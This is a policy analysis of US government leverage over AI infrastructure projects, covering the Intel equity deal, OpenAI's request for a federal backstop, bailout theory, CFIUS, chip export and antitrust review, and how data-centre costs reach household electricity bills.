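### How Intel's grant became a share stake

Intel received the largest award under the CHIPS Act. It had collected only $2.2 billion by the time President Trump returned to office in 2025 and called the act "a horrible, horrible thing", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), a commentary on court papers from a shareholder's lawsuit.

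On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in China. Trump met Tan four days later and praised him. On 18 August a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief that the government wanted shares in return for the money. According to board minutes quoted in the lawsuit, the lawyer warned Intel against "the mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said that rejection would have consequences he could not predict. Intel signed on 22 August.

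Intel announced that the government had agreed to take 433.3 million of its shares, a 9.9% stake, at $20.47 each. The government paid the $8.9 billion price with grants that Intel had already won but not yet collected. Intel called this an investment, while Trump boasted of having "paid ZERO". Both descriptions are partly right. The government spent no more than it had already promised, but Intel no longer had to meet the original conditions to get most of the money. *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* (Kasanmascheff) gives details of the exchange.

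| | Original grant | Share agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | As Intel reaches milestones | $5.7 billion at once, and up to $3.2 billion for work on secure chipmaking |
| If Intel builds slowly | Later instalments wait | Intel keeps the $7.9 billion it has |
| If Intel does well | Profit sharing | The government's shares rise |
| Government's vote | None | Generally follows the board's recommendation |

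Intel still may not use the money for buybacks or expand in certain countries. But the government has lost its main way to make Intel build. Under the original grant, the long delay at Intel's Ohio fabs would have held up payments. The shares don't replace this influence, because they come with no board seat and no right to information. The government has a warrant for another 5%, which it can use only if Intel gives up control of its manufacturing business.

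In practice the government's influence goes beyond the contract. In August 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick approved Intel's plan to sell $20 billion of new shares after Tan contacted him, according to a Semafor report cited in Asianet Newsable's *US Government Reportedly Won't Participate In INTC's First Stock Sale Since 1971*. Officials can also press companies in which the government has no stake. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump and Vice President Vance urged Nvidia's directors to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive on 12 November, and that the board did so within 11 days.

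The best argument for the Intel deal is that taxpayers got something for money the government would otherwise have given away. The Los Angeles Times valued the government's stake at $27.1 billion on 1 December 2026, down from $61.7 billion at the June peak. That figure is too high, because Intel set aside about 159 million of the shares and releases them only as it receives the secure-chipmaking payments. By late September the government had about 299 million shares, worth $18.7 billion at the December price, which is still more than three times the $5.7 billion it paid at closing.

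The gain doesn't show whether the deal was proper. The government now profits when Intel does well, and it also decides on tariffs, export licences and subsidies for Intel's competitors. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit call the deal extortion, and say the minutes contain no sign that directors took legal advice on whether the government could demand shares. The Commerce Department replies that the act lets it enter into such transactions "as may be necessary". A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December, according to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026).

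### The government's part in the Ohio campus

Officials can influence a project without giving it a grant, as they did with the campus OpenAI is leasing in Pike County, Ohio. The government enriched uranium for weapons there during the Cold War and has since spent billions of dollars cleaning up the site. The Energy Department listed it among 16 federal sites where technology companies could build data centres. On 20 March 2026 the department announced a partnership with SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio for a 10-gigawatt data centre and up to 10 gigawatts of new power, according to AP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026). In July it announced a similar project at a Kentucky uranium site, ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reported.

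Japan is to provide $33.3 billion for the Ohio gas plants, or about $3.6 billion per gigawatt. The money is part of the $550 billion Japan promised to invest in the United States under a trade deal, according to Reuters' *Japan’s SoftBank and AEP strike public-private deal for Ohio natural gas power* (2026). Under a memorandum the two governments signed in September 2025, the US President chooses the investments from those recommended by a committee that the Commerce Secretary chairs. The two countries split the cash from the investments equally until Japan has received an agreed amount, and the United States then takes 90%.

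A July 2026 report on Nvidia's talks about a guarantee, carried by Mint, described the 9.2 gigawatts of power as under the US government's control. Citing unnamed people, it said Lutnick was involved in deciding who would get it. Ready power is scarce, so whoever allocates that much can decide which developer grows fastest. The government could use that position to ask for lower local electricity bills or regular reports on the project's finances. Without published criteria, it could also reward political friends, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had.

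Government involvement also makes a later failure more awkward. Steffen (2026) reported in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* that an assistant energy secretary was still promoting the project in October 2026. If OpenAI stopped paying rent there, officials would have to explain an idle power station on federal land as well as a company's losses.

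### The backstop episode

The possibility of a federal rescue became a public issue in the autumn of 2025. On 27 October Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, with two requests that later accounts often treated as one (Lehane, 2025). He asked the government and Congress to extend the 35% chip-factory tax credit to grid components, AI servers and AI data centres, which he said would "lower the effective cost of capital". He also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, especially those making materials and grid equipment in markets that China distorts.

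At a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow companies to finance data-centre chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered, "Exactly." After a public outcry, she said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point".

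Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said, "There will be no federal bailout of AI." He added that the country had at least five leading developers, so others would replace one that failed. On 7 November Altman repeated the request for a wider tax credit (Business Day, 2025), so OpenAI had withdrawn only the idea of guarantees for its own data centres.

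Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and Kratsios on 18 November. In the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, she suggested that OpenAI might be trying to "entangle itself with the federal government and the broader economy" so that a rescue became unavoidable. She wanted to know:

- which forms of assistance the administration planned to give AI companies
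- whether it should use the chip-factory credit or the Defense Production Act, a law for supporting essential industries, to help them
- who at the White House had met AI companies about a backstop, and when
- whether officials had prepared "any plans or proposals to provide an explicit or implicit backstop", and how taxpayers would share the benefits.

Warren's letter to the White House overstated one point, saying that OpenAI wanted the Defense Production Act to support its data centres. Lehane had proposed using it for suppliers, which would help OpenAI only indirectly. Warren set a deadline of 1 December for a reply, but the White House never answered, according to her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026). OpenAI referred FedScoop to Altman's post, according to the site's *Warren wants Trump White House to promise it won’t bail out OpenAI*.

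Warren (2026) then wrote to Altman on 28 January 2026, asking for OpenAI's revenue projections to 2032, the terms of each partnership and its spending commitments for the next 12 months. She also asked, "What conversations has OpenAI had with the U.S. government about federal loan guarantees", and whether the company would share any gains from public support with taxpayers. She set a deadline of 13 February.

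Warren estimated that OpenAI would fall up to $300 billion short of its $1.4 trillion in commitments. She subtracted projected revenue of $1.1 trillion, made up of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years. The estimate is rough because it leaves out revenue before 2028 and money from investors, which overstates the gap, and wages and all other costs, which understates it. By July OpenAI was forecasting revenue of $350 billion for 2030 alone.

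### What the support would be worth

The credit that OpenAI still wants would be worth more to a one-gigawatt project than the federal guarantee it disavowed, based on the earlier prices of $32.3 billion for chips, servers and networks and $15 billion for the rest of the site. The table assumes that the guarantee would lower the interest rate on a five-year equipment loan from 8.5% to 4.5%.

| Support for one gigawatt | Benefit to the project | Cost to taxpayers |
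|---|---|---|
| 35% credit on the site, buildings and power equipment | Up to $5.3 billion | The same |
| 35% credit on everything | Up to $16.6 billion | The same |
| Guarantee of the equipment loan | About $4.2 billion over five years | Nothing if the borrower repays; about $4 billion if it defaults after two years and the chips have lost half their value |

Warren asked whether the credit would cover "data center chip purchases", which would roughly triple its value. If all 30 gigawatts of OpenAI's 2030 target were new and eligible, a credit covering everything, including chips, would cost nearly $500 billion, almost ten times the CHIPS Act's $52 billion. Much of the benefit would go first to the companies that own the data centres, such as Oracle or SB Energy, and reach OpenAI only if they lowered its rent.

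Supporters can answer that a credit exposes the government to no further loss if the owner fails, and that it pays only for what somebody has built. But the credit also pays for what companies would have built anyway, and the hyperscalers are already spending more than $700 billion this year without it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* argues that Congress should attach clear and measurable public-benefit requirements to any support. That would make the credit more like a CHIPS grant and restore some of officials' influence.

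### Moral hazard

People take more risk when somebody else will bear the loss, which economists call moral hazard. For example, a project that costs $10 billion might have an even chance of being worth $16 billion or $2 billion. On average it is worth $9 billion, so nobody should build it. The owner puts in $2 billion and borrows $8 billion from lenders who, for simplicity, want only to get their money back on average.

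| | Lenders expect no rescue | Lenders expect a full rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment they require if the project succeeds | $14 billion | $8 billion |
| What the owner keeps if it succeeds | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Owner's average return on $2 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Average cost to the public | Nothing | $3 billion |

Without a rescue, the lenders recover only $2 billion if the project fails, so they charge enough interest to make the project unattractive to the owner. If they expect the government to repay them, they lend at low interest rates, and the owner builds a project that loses $1 billion on average. The lenders' expectation is enough to cause this, even if the government has promised nothing. In 1991 the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that creditors of the mortgage company Fannie Mae and similar enterprises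 behaved like insured depositors, although the government had no legal duty to protect them.

The terms of AI loans give some evidence of whether lenders expect a bailout. OpenAI and Anthropic needed their suppliers' guarantees to borrow on good terms, and CoreWeave faces yields of nearly 15%. Lenders confident of a federal rescue would not ask for such guarantees or yields, so moral hazard from an expected bailout looks limited among these borrowers so far. The evidence is weaker for Oracle or the large banks, which the government might be more likely to help.

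### Open and hidden bailouts

In *Overt and Covert Bailouts* (1992), the law professor Cheryl Block studied earlier rescues and defined a bailout as government help intended to keep a financially distressed enterprise from failing. She distinguished this from an incentive subsidy, which encourages an activity whatever the company's financial health. By these definitions, OpenAI's request for a tax credit was a request for a subsidy, but the same credit would be a bailout if Congress passed it to save developers that were about to fail.

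Block also distinguished overt bailouts, such as direct payments, loans and guarantees, from covert ones, which help a failing company through tax breaks, lighter regulation or protection from competitors. The carmaker Chrysler received both kinds. In 1979 Congress authorised up to $1.5 billion of loan guarantees, on condition that banks, workers, suppliers and others contributed at least $1.43 billion. Chrysler repaid the loans early, and the government made $311.1 million on warrants it had taken as security. In 1981 Congress also changed the tax rules so that companies with losses could in effect sell their unused deductions, and Chrysler reported gains of $68.3 million from such deals over three years. Few people outside the industry would have recognised the tax change as a rescue, which is why Block wanted covert bailouts to get the same scrutiny as overt ones.

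In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer count the 2026 permitting bill, the SEC staff letter on data-centre bonds and a White House push to limit liability for cyberattacks as covert bailouts. This stretches Block's definition, because all three also help companies that are in no distress, and the SEC staff wrote their letter in July, before the autumn selloff in AI shares. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer are more convincing when they argue that such measures shift risk from the industry to other people without any vote on spending public money.

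### Whether an AI developer is too entangled to fail

The 2016 article *A Framework for Bailout Regulation* proposes judging a rescue by factors such as the effect of the firm's failure on the wider economy, the moral hazard the rescue creates and its unfairness to other firms. OpenAI is a useful case because Warren named it in her charge.

The argument that OpenAI is too entangled to fail starts with its partners, which had borrowed almost $100 billion by late 2025 to build data centres for it, according to a Financial Times report that Warren cited. Its contracts also support the growth forecasts of Oracle, CoreWeave and SB Energy, and a default could lower the value of AI shares that millions of people hold through pension funds. The AI industry accounts for about 3.6% of the American economy, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Officials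 might also hesitate to let a leading American developer fail while the country is competing with China.

OpenAI, however, is unlike a bank. A failing bank can lose its deposits in days and interrupt other people's payments. If OpenAI failed, its customers could move to Anthropic or Google. The company could also keep running in bankruptcy, with a court stopping creditors from collecting while they negotiated new terms. Other tenants could still use the chips and buildings. Even if lenders lost half of the $100 billion, the loss would be less than a fifth of what American banks earned in 2024, and banks hold only part of the debt. A rescue would also be unfair to rivals that had ordered less.

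One developer's failure looks survivable if demand for AI holds up. A general slump would be more dangerous because OpenAI's partners and competitors would be in trouble at the same time. Even then, the government could support the lenders and let the developer go bankrupt. The law favors this approach, since Congress in 2010 barred the Federal Reserve from using its emergency lending to save a single failing company. Intel's case suggests that an administration could still support one company by reusing money that Congress approved for something else.

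Some Democrats want to rule out a rescue in advance. On 29 October 2026 Representatives Maxine Waters and Greg Casar introduced a House resolution stating that Congress "must refuse to provide any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to companies failing because of AI, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. The resolution calls on Congress to help workers and others harmed instead. Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution in the Senate. Neither would have the force of law, and a later Congress could reverse even a statute. Block doubts such promises in *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*, expecting governments to step in if conditions become bad enough and to use indirect methods if Congress bans direct ones.

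### Letters and subpoenas

Warren could not make anyone answer because she wrote as a member of the minority party. A senator's letter can attract publicity and put a refusal on record, but the recipient can legally ignore it.

A committee subpoena is an order to produce documents or testify. Many House committee chairs can issue one alone, while Senate committees usually need a majority vote or the agreement of the senior member of the other party. The inquiry must serve a legislative purpose, such as deciding whether to change the tax credit. If the recipient refuses, the full chamber can hold it in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. The chamber can also ask a court to enforce the order.

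Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Warren would normally become chair of the Banking Committee, and could ask OpenAI her unanswered questions again, this time under subpoena. The committee oversees banks, securities markets and the Defense Production Act, so its remit includes loans and guarantees for data centres. It could demand the contracts that OpenAI has not had to publish, including their cancellation terms. Confidentiality agreements with suppliers would not excuse OpenAI from complying.

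The administration would be harder to compel. If Lutnick refused to hand over records on the Ohio power, Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute him, and a civil case could last longer than the Congress that started it. Democrats also lack the votes to impose conditions on public money over the President's objection, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Democrats could still refuse to pass a wider tax credit or approve money for new guarantees.

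## Foreign-investment, export and competition review

A privately funded project may still need government permission. American agencies can review foreign investments in American companies, exports of advanced chips, and one company's purchase of a large part of another. Altman's 2024 plan for chip factories, which was to draw on Gulf money, raised the possibility of all three reviews.

### Foreign investment

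The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies, chaired by the Treasury, that examines whether a foreign investment threatens national security. It can review any purchase that could give a foreigner control of an American business, as well as smaller stakes in businesses that deal with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS can review a smaller stake only if it gives the investor access to certain information, certain rights or a part in important decisions, according to the Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Transactions by Foreign Persons Involving Real Estate* (2020).

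Most CFIUS filings are voluntary. CFIUS requires one for some deals involving critical technologies, and for deals that give a foreign government a "substantial interest" in certain sensitive businesses. This generally means that an investor in which a foreign state holds at least 49% buys at least 25% of the votes in the business.

The Committee answers a short declaration within 30 days. A full notice starts a 45-day review. The Committee can then investigate for another 45 days, or 60 in unusual cases. According to National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*, cases that ended in the review stage in 2025 took 45 days on average, and those that went on to an investigation took 83. These averages leave out days when the government had no funding, including 43 days that autumn. Companies withdrew 61 of their 207 notices and refiled 51 of those, which starts a new review period.

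The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can set conditions on a deal, and the President can ban a deal or order a sale. In 2025 the Committee imposed conditions in 15 cases, about 7% of notices, compared with 23% in 2022. The President banned two deals, and companies abandoned seven others because they could not agree on security terms with the Committee.

Greenfield investment, which means building a new facility instead of buying an existing business, mostly falls outside these powers. The table applies the examples in Treasury's *Transactions that are covered control transactions* to a foreign fund that wants to invest $10 billion in an American data centre.

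| What the fund does | Can CFIUS review it as a purchase of control? |
|---|---|
| Buys a company that runs data centres | Yes |
| Sets up a subsidiary, hires staff and builds | No |
| Takes control of an American start-up that already has staff, offices and business plans | Yes |
| Puts cash into a 50-50 venture to which an American partner adds only land and equipment | No |
| Joins the same venture, but the partner also adds know-how and other assets that together make up a business | Yes |

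CFIUS has separate authority over land near listed military sites. In testimony on openparliament.ca, a witness told Canadian members of parliament about a greenfield project that CFIUS could not review because no listed site was nearby. CFIUS later extended its list to cover the location. The witness believed that Canada does review greenfield investments, so the gap in American review is a policy choice that Congress could reverse.

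In a February 2025 memorandum, *America First Investment Policy* (The White House, 2025), President Trump promised to seek more authority over greenfield projects. The promise is aimed at keeping foreign adversaries such as China out of sensitive technologies, so it would probably not affect Gulf funds. The memorandum also welcomes passive stakes from all foreign investors and promises allied investors a faster review.

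Gulf funds had asked for a fast track for US deals, complaining that reviews were slow and hard to understand (Martin, 2026, *Gulf funds may be getting their wish for fast-track US deals*). Treasury expects to introduce one in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). Under the proposal, an investor would need at least three filings in the past three years and would give details of its ownership in advance (Mondaq, 2026, *Public Comments Closing Soon On Known Investor Program*). Joining the program would not guarantee approval.

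### Chip exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who may receive advanced American chips abroad. Until November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send them to about 40 countries, or to a customer anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another restricted country, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

When a company applies for a licence to export AI chips, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other departments consider whether the chips could reach a hostile government and whether the buyer can protect them. An executive order gives them 90 days to decide or refer the case to the President, though time spent waiting for information can be excluded. BIS can refuse a licence, attach conditions or exempt named buyers from needing one.

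A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list, with an exception for certain American-linked buyers. It also requires exporters to get a licence for any overseas data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With their servers, those chips draw roughly one megawatt, a thousandth of the power of the gigawatt sites developers now plan.

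### Competition

Competition authorities assess whether a merger would substantially reduce competition. They must first establish that a merger, or something close to one, has taken place, and the test for this differs between jurisdictions.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a deal in | Buying shares or assets above a threshold, with exemptions | Lasting control of a company, if the companies' sales are large enough | "Material influence" over a company, if it passes a test of size or market share |
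| Time | 30 days, and often many months more if officials demand documents | 25 working days, then usually 90 or more | 40 working days, then 24 weeks or more |
| Strongest power | Ask a court to block the deal | Block the deal | Block the deal |

The American notification threshold is $133.9 million in 2026, according to Compute Law Blog's *Antitrust and HSR review for AI data center deals*. Deals above that threshold and worth up to $535.5 million require notification only if the parties also meet a size test. Purchases of new goods in the ordinary course of business are exempt, according to Code of Federal Regulations' *16 C.F.R. Part 802*, and this normally covers chips. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares merger enforcement with the Justice Department, agreed in FTC (2022) that a buyer could acquire a data-centre building without notification if it did not run the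 business inside. Other companies have argued to FTC staff that sites under construction are exempt until they are nearly ready to operate.

American law also bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies. This rule applies even if neither company buys any part of the other, and the usual remedy is for the person to resign from one of them.

Under the European Union's foreign subsidies rules, the Commission also examines large purchases of European companies by buyers with government support. In 2024 it let the Emirati telecoms company e& buy part of the Czech group PPF Telecom only after the UAE agreed to drop an unlimited state guarantee. Britain's national security law requires buyers, including British ones, to notify the government of stakes above 25% in companies working in AI and other sensitive fields. Both laws apply mainly to acquisitions.

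### Altman's 2024 plan

Altman told some potential investors that he could not go ahead without approval from Washington, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral. He met Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary. But no agency had the power to approve the whole plan, so the reviews would have applied to its parts.

| Feature of the plan | Review it would have met |
|---|---|
| A Gulf fund buys control of an existing American chip company, or a smaller stake with access to its technology | CFIUS |
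| A Gulf fund sets up a new company and builds fabs in the United States | None, unless the land is near a listed site |
| Investors buy large stakes in the new company | Merger notification, unless the stakes are small and passive |
| Some fabs or data centres are in the Gulf | Export licences for advanced chips and some chipmaking machines |
| Altman directs both OpenAI and the new company | The ban on shared directors, if the two compete |
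| OpenAI promises to buy the chips | None in advance |
| The whole plan costs $5 trillion to $7 trillion | None |

CFIUS's power to review the project could have depended on the order of events, even if a Gulf fund ended up owning the same factory. If Altman had founded the company, hired staff and then sold control to the fund, the sale would have resembled the start-up transaction in the Treasury's examples, which CFIUS covers. If the fund had founded the company, the project would have counted as a greenfield investment, which CFIUS generally does not cover.

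The ban on shared directors also looks like less of an obstacle than the press reports implied, because a chipmaker that supplies OpenAI competes with it only if the two sell similar products. TechCentral mentions a more likely problem, that antitrust officials might object if the new company made chips only for OpenAI.

Altman still had practical reasons to seek approval. Raimondo's department controlled export licences and CHIPS Act grants, and it was a member of CFIUS. According to Martin, Saudi Aramco's venture arm had already had to give up its stake in an Altman-backed chip start-up in 2023 because of CFIUS.

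In earlier cases, President Trump stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying Qualcomm, and blocked a Chinese-funded firm from buying Lattice Semiconductor, according to Nover in *Sam Altman's wish on a $7 trillion star*. Hanna Dohmen, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Nover that officials would probably be reluctant to accept UAE involvement in American chip manufacturing because of Emirati companies' links with China.

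### Gulf money in American projects

Less than a year after Dohmen's comment, the UAE fund MGX became a shareholder in Stargate, with Trump's public backing. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so the public cannot check whether MGX filed. Stargate was a new company formed to build data centres, so it resembles the greenfield examples. A review would have been more likely if MGX had received access to OpenAI's technology or a say in important decisions.

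MGX's later purchase of Aligned Data Centers is a clearer case. MGX and partners including BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners completed the purchase, valued at about $40 billion, in 2026, according to Gulf News' *MGX completes $40 billion acquisition of Aligned Data Centres*. Aligned, based in Dallas, has 51 campuses with 6.4 gigawatts of operating and planned capacity. A purchase of that size requires merger notification, and CFIUS could also review it if MGX gained control or important rights.

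The buyers kept Aligned's American managers, but that would not exempt the deal from CFIUS review. In the Treasury's examples, an owner that could replace the directors has control even if it never replaces them. If the same investors had built 51 new campuses instead, they could have avoided both reviews.

Gulf funds also hold stakes in AI developers. MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). None of the Gulf investors held the 5% of Anthropic that would have required the company to name them in its S-1, so the filing did not show how much they owned. CFIUS cannot review these stakes if they carry no special access or influence. There is a good case for this, since an investor that cannot see a company's technology or affect its decisions poses little security risk. However, a developer that needs more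 money every year may listen to a large investor, even one with no formal rights.

### Chips for Gulf data centres

Export licensing has given American officials much more influence over Gulf projects. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on AI cooperation, including sales of Nvidia chips to G42, the Abu Dhabi company that Altman had approached in 2024. The UAE also agreed to finance American data centres at least as large as those it builds at home. The main Emirati project, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster whose partners are G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. It is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus expected to cost more than $30 billion, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026).

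Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress said in Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (2026) that a year after the agreement, officials had approved only a fraction of the promised chips and G42 had received none.

In July 2026 BIS changed course with a new rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), which lets UAE government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42 receive advanced chips without a licence. Eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle, can do the same for their sites in the UAE. BIS also intends to "favorably review" chip licence applications involving MGX. The rule took effect without a public comment period, which export law allows.

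Under the exemption, G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. Export-control specialists interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) said they had never seen such a requirement and did not know how the companies could meet it. The companies might only have to register in an American state, or they might have to sell a majority stake. June Park, a political economist, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring.

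The condition shows how far a government can go when a project depends on its permission to import chips. BIS could ask a foreign company building its own data centre abroad to change nationality because no competitor's chips yet match Nvidia's for training, and AMD's need the same American approval. CFIUS could not have asked for this. But the decision depended heavily on foreign policy. In the rule, BIS cites the UAE's support in the war with Iran and does not consider whether the campus makes financial sense.

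The November rule kept the licence requirement for other buyers in the UAE, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). On 20 November Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas, but he has not yet done so. Such a tax would affect investment more directly than licensing does.

### Suppliers that own part of their customers

American notification rules leave suppliers several ways to acquire part of a customer without filing:

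- **Small passive stakes.** An investor with 10% or less of the votes is exempt if it has no intention of influencing business decisions, according to Legal 500. Nvidia's $30 billion would have bought under 4% of OpenAI at the valuation in Business Standard's *Why Nvidia scrapped its $100 bn OpenAI deal for a $30bn investment* (2026). Officials could still dispute whether such an important supplier is passive.
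- **Interests in a limited liability company.** These generally require a filing only if they bring at least half of the profits or assets. Microsoft's $13 billion was for what would be 49% of an OpenAI subsidiary, according to Fast Company's *Feds to open antitrust inquiries of Microsoft, OpenAI, and Nvidia*.
- **Convertible notes and warrants.** The holder normally files only when turning them into voting shares. Amazon holds such notes in Anthropic. The rule works the same way for customers that buy into suppliers, such as OpenAI, which received warrants for 160 million AMD shares.

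Merger filings are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which of these investors filed anyway.

European authorities looked at some of the same stakes and found that they lacked jurisdiction. In 2024 the European Commission concluded that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control, so there was no new merger to review. It had already found that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic fell outside its powers.

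The FTC took a different approach. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about their partnerships, using a power that requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. Unlike a senator's letter, such an order is legally binding. Staff published the results in FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They found that the cloud companies had received:

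- significant equity and a share of the developers' revenue
- consultation, control or exclusivity rights, to varying degrees
- promises that the developer would spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud, which staff called "circular spending"
- confidential information about the developers' models, finances and customers.

Staff worried that the deals could make it expensive for a developer to change its cloud supplier and could leave other developers short of computing power. They also warned that a cloud company might use a partner's information to build competing products. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. The evidence from the companies ran only to September 2024.

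Some of those worries are now better founded than others. OpenAI and Anthropic buy from several competing suppliers, which makes it less likely that a single cloud company could trap either of them. But their contracts are also far larger than before and often cannot be cancelled, so leaving any one supplier has become more expensive. The law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the study's importance under the Trump administration as uncertain.

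### Inquiries since the study

The Justice Department has since focused on Nvidia. It is examining the company's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as well as its investments and sales practices, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Officials have also asked whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers that bought its networking equipment. Nvidia declined to comment. The inquiry may not lead to a case.

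Another investigation concerns Nvidia's December 2025 deal with the chip start-up Groq, which avoided the usual merger review. Nvidia licensed technology from Groq and hired its chief executive and chief operating officer. Officials are examining whether the companies chose that structure to escape scrutiny, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*. Nvidia could be fined, but people familiar with the case do not expect the department to undo the deal. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal call such arrangements "de facto mergers". Groq still sells cloud services and was raising $350 million in August 2026, so Nvidia can argue that it did not simply absorb a competitor.

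### Large contracts between American companies

OpenAI's agreement with Oracle, worth more than $300 billion, appears to need no foreign-investment, export or competition review. Both companies are American, the data centres are in the United States, and Oracle is selling a service; neither company is buying the other. SpaceX can likewise build the first phase of Terafab on its own, without a merger or a foreign buyer.

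A foreign owner does not necessarily change this. SoftBank already owns SB Energy, so building the Ohio campus involves no new purchase of an American business. Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee does not transfer control of a company either, though Nvidia may have to file for the SB Energy shares it is buying.

A few of these rules and reviews take size into account. The dollar threshold for merger notification applies to the value of the shares or assets acquired, not to construction spending. The November export rule sets a limit on computing power, but it counts only what restricted customers can use. The FTC chose the three partnerships it studied because they were the largest, but it cannot block a contract through a study.

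Antitrust law can also apply to the terms of a domestic contract after the companies have signed it. An exclusive supply agreement is illegal if it shuts competitors out of a substantial part of the market. In *Tampa Electric* (1961), the Supreme Court upheld a 20-year coal contract worth about $128 million because it covered less than 1% of the relevant market. OpenAI's Ohio campus will use almost only Nvidia equipment, so a court would compare its purchases with the whole market for AI chips. A single campus might pass that test, but a series of similar deals by a supplier as dominant as Nvidia would be harder to defend.

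Antitrust investigations are slow. The Justice Department took the lead in investigating Nvidia in 2024 and was still asking questions in October 2026, which is longer than it can take to build a large data centre.

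## Electricity bills, land and local consent

A data-centre project between American companies can avoid foreign-investment, export and competition review, but it still needs land and electricity. State regulators approve most of the charges it pays for grid power, and local officials often decide whether it can use its chosen site. Both decisions affect residents, partly because some of a data centre's costs can be added to their electricity bills.

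### How the costs reach other customers

A utility usually has a monopoly on delivering electricity in its area. A state commission sets the utility's prices so that it recovers its costs and earns a return on what it has built. When a large data centre asks to connect, the utility builds lines and substations and, in many states, power plants too. It spreads their cost across all its customers, who pay it off, often over 30 years or more.

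Suppose a utility serves a million households that each use 10 megawatt-hours a year, and its lines and plants cost $600 million a year. Each household pays $600 a year towards them. A data centre then connects and uses 5 million megawatt-hours a year, and the equipment built for it costs another $450 million a year. If the utility charges everyone the same price per megawatt-hour, that price rises from $60 to $70, and each household pays $700 a year. The data centre pays $350 million a year, which is $100 million less than the cost of the equipment built for it.

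By the same arithmetic, a data centre can also lower bills. If the new equipment cost only $150 million a year, the price would fall to $50, because the data centre would help pay for the old grid. In this example, households pay more only if the data centre adds more than $300 million a year in costs.

The bigger risk for households is that the data centre shrinks or closes. If it used half the planned electricity, each household would pay $840. If it closed, each would pay $1,050, because the utility would still be paying for equipment that nobody needed.

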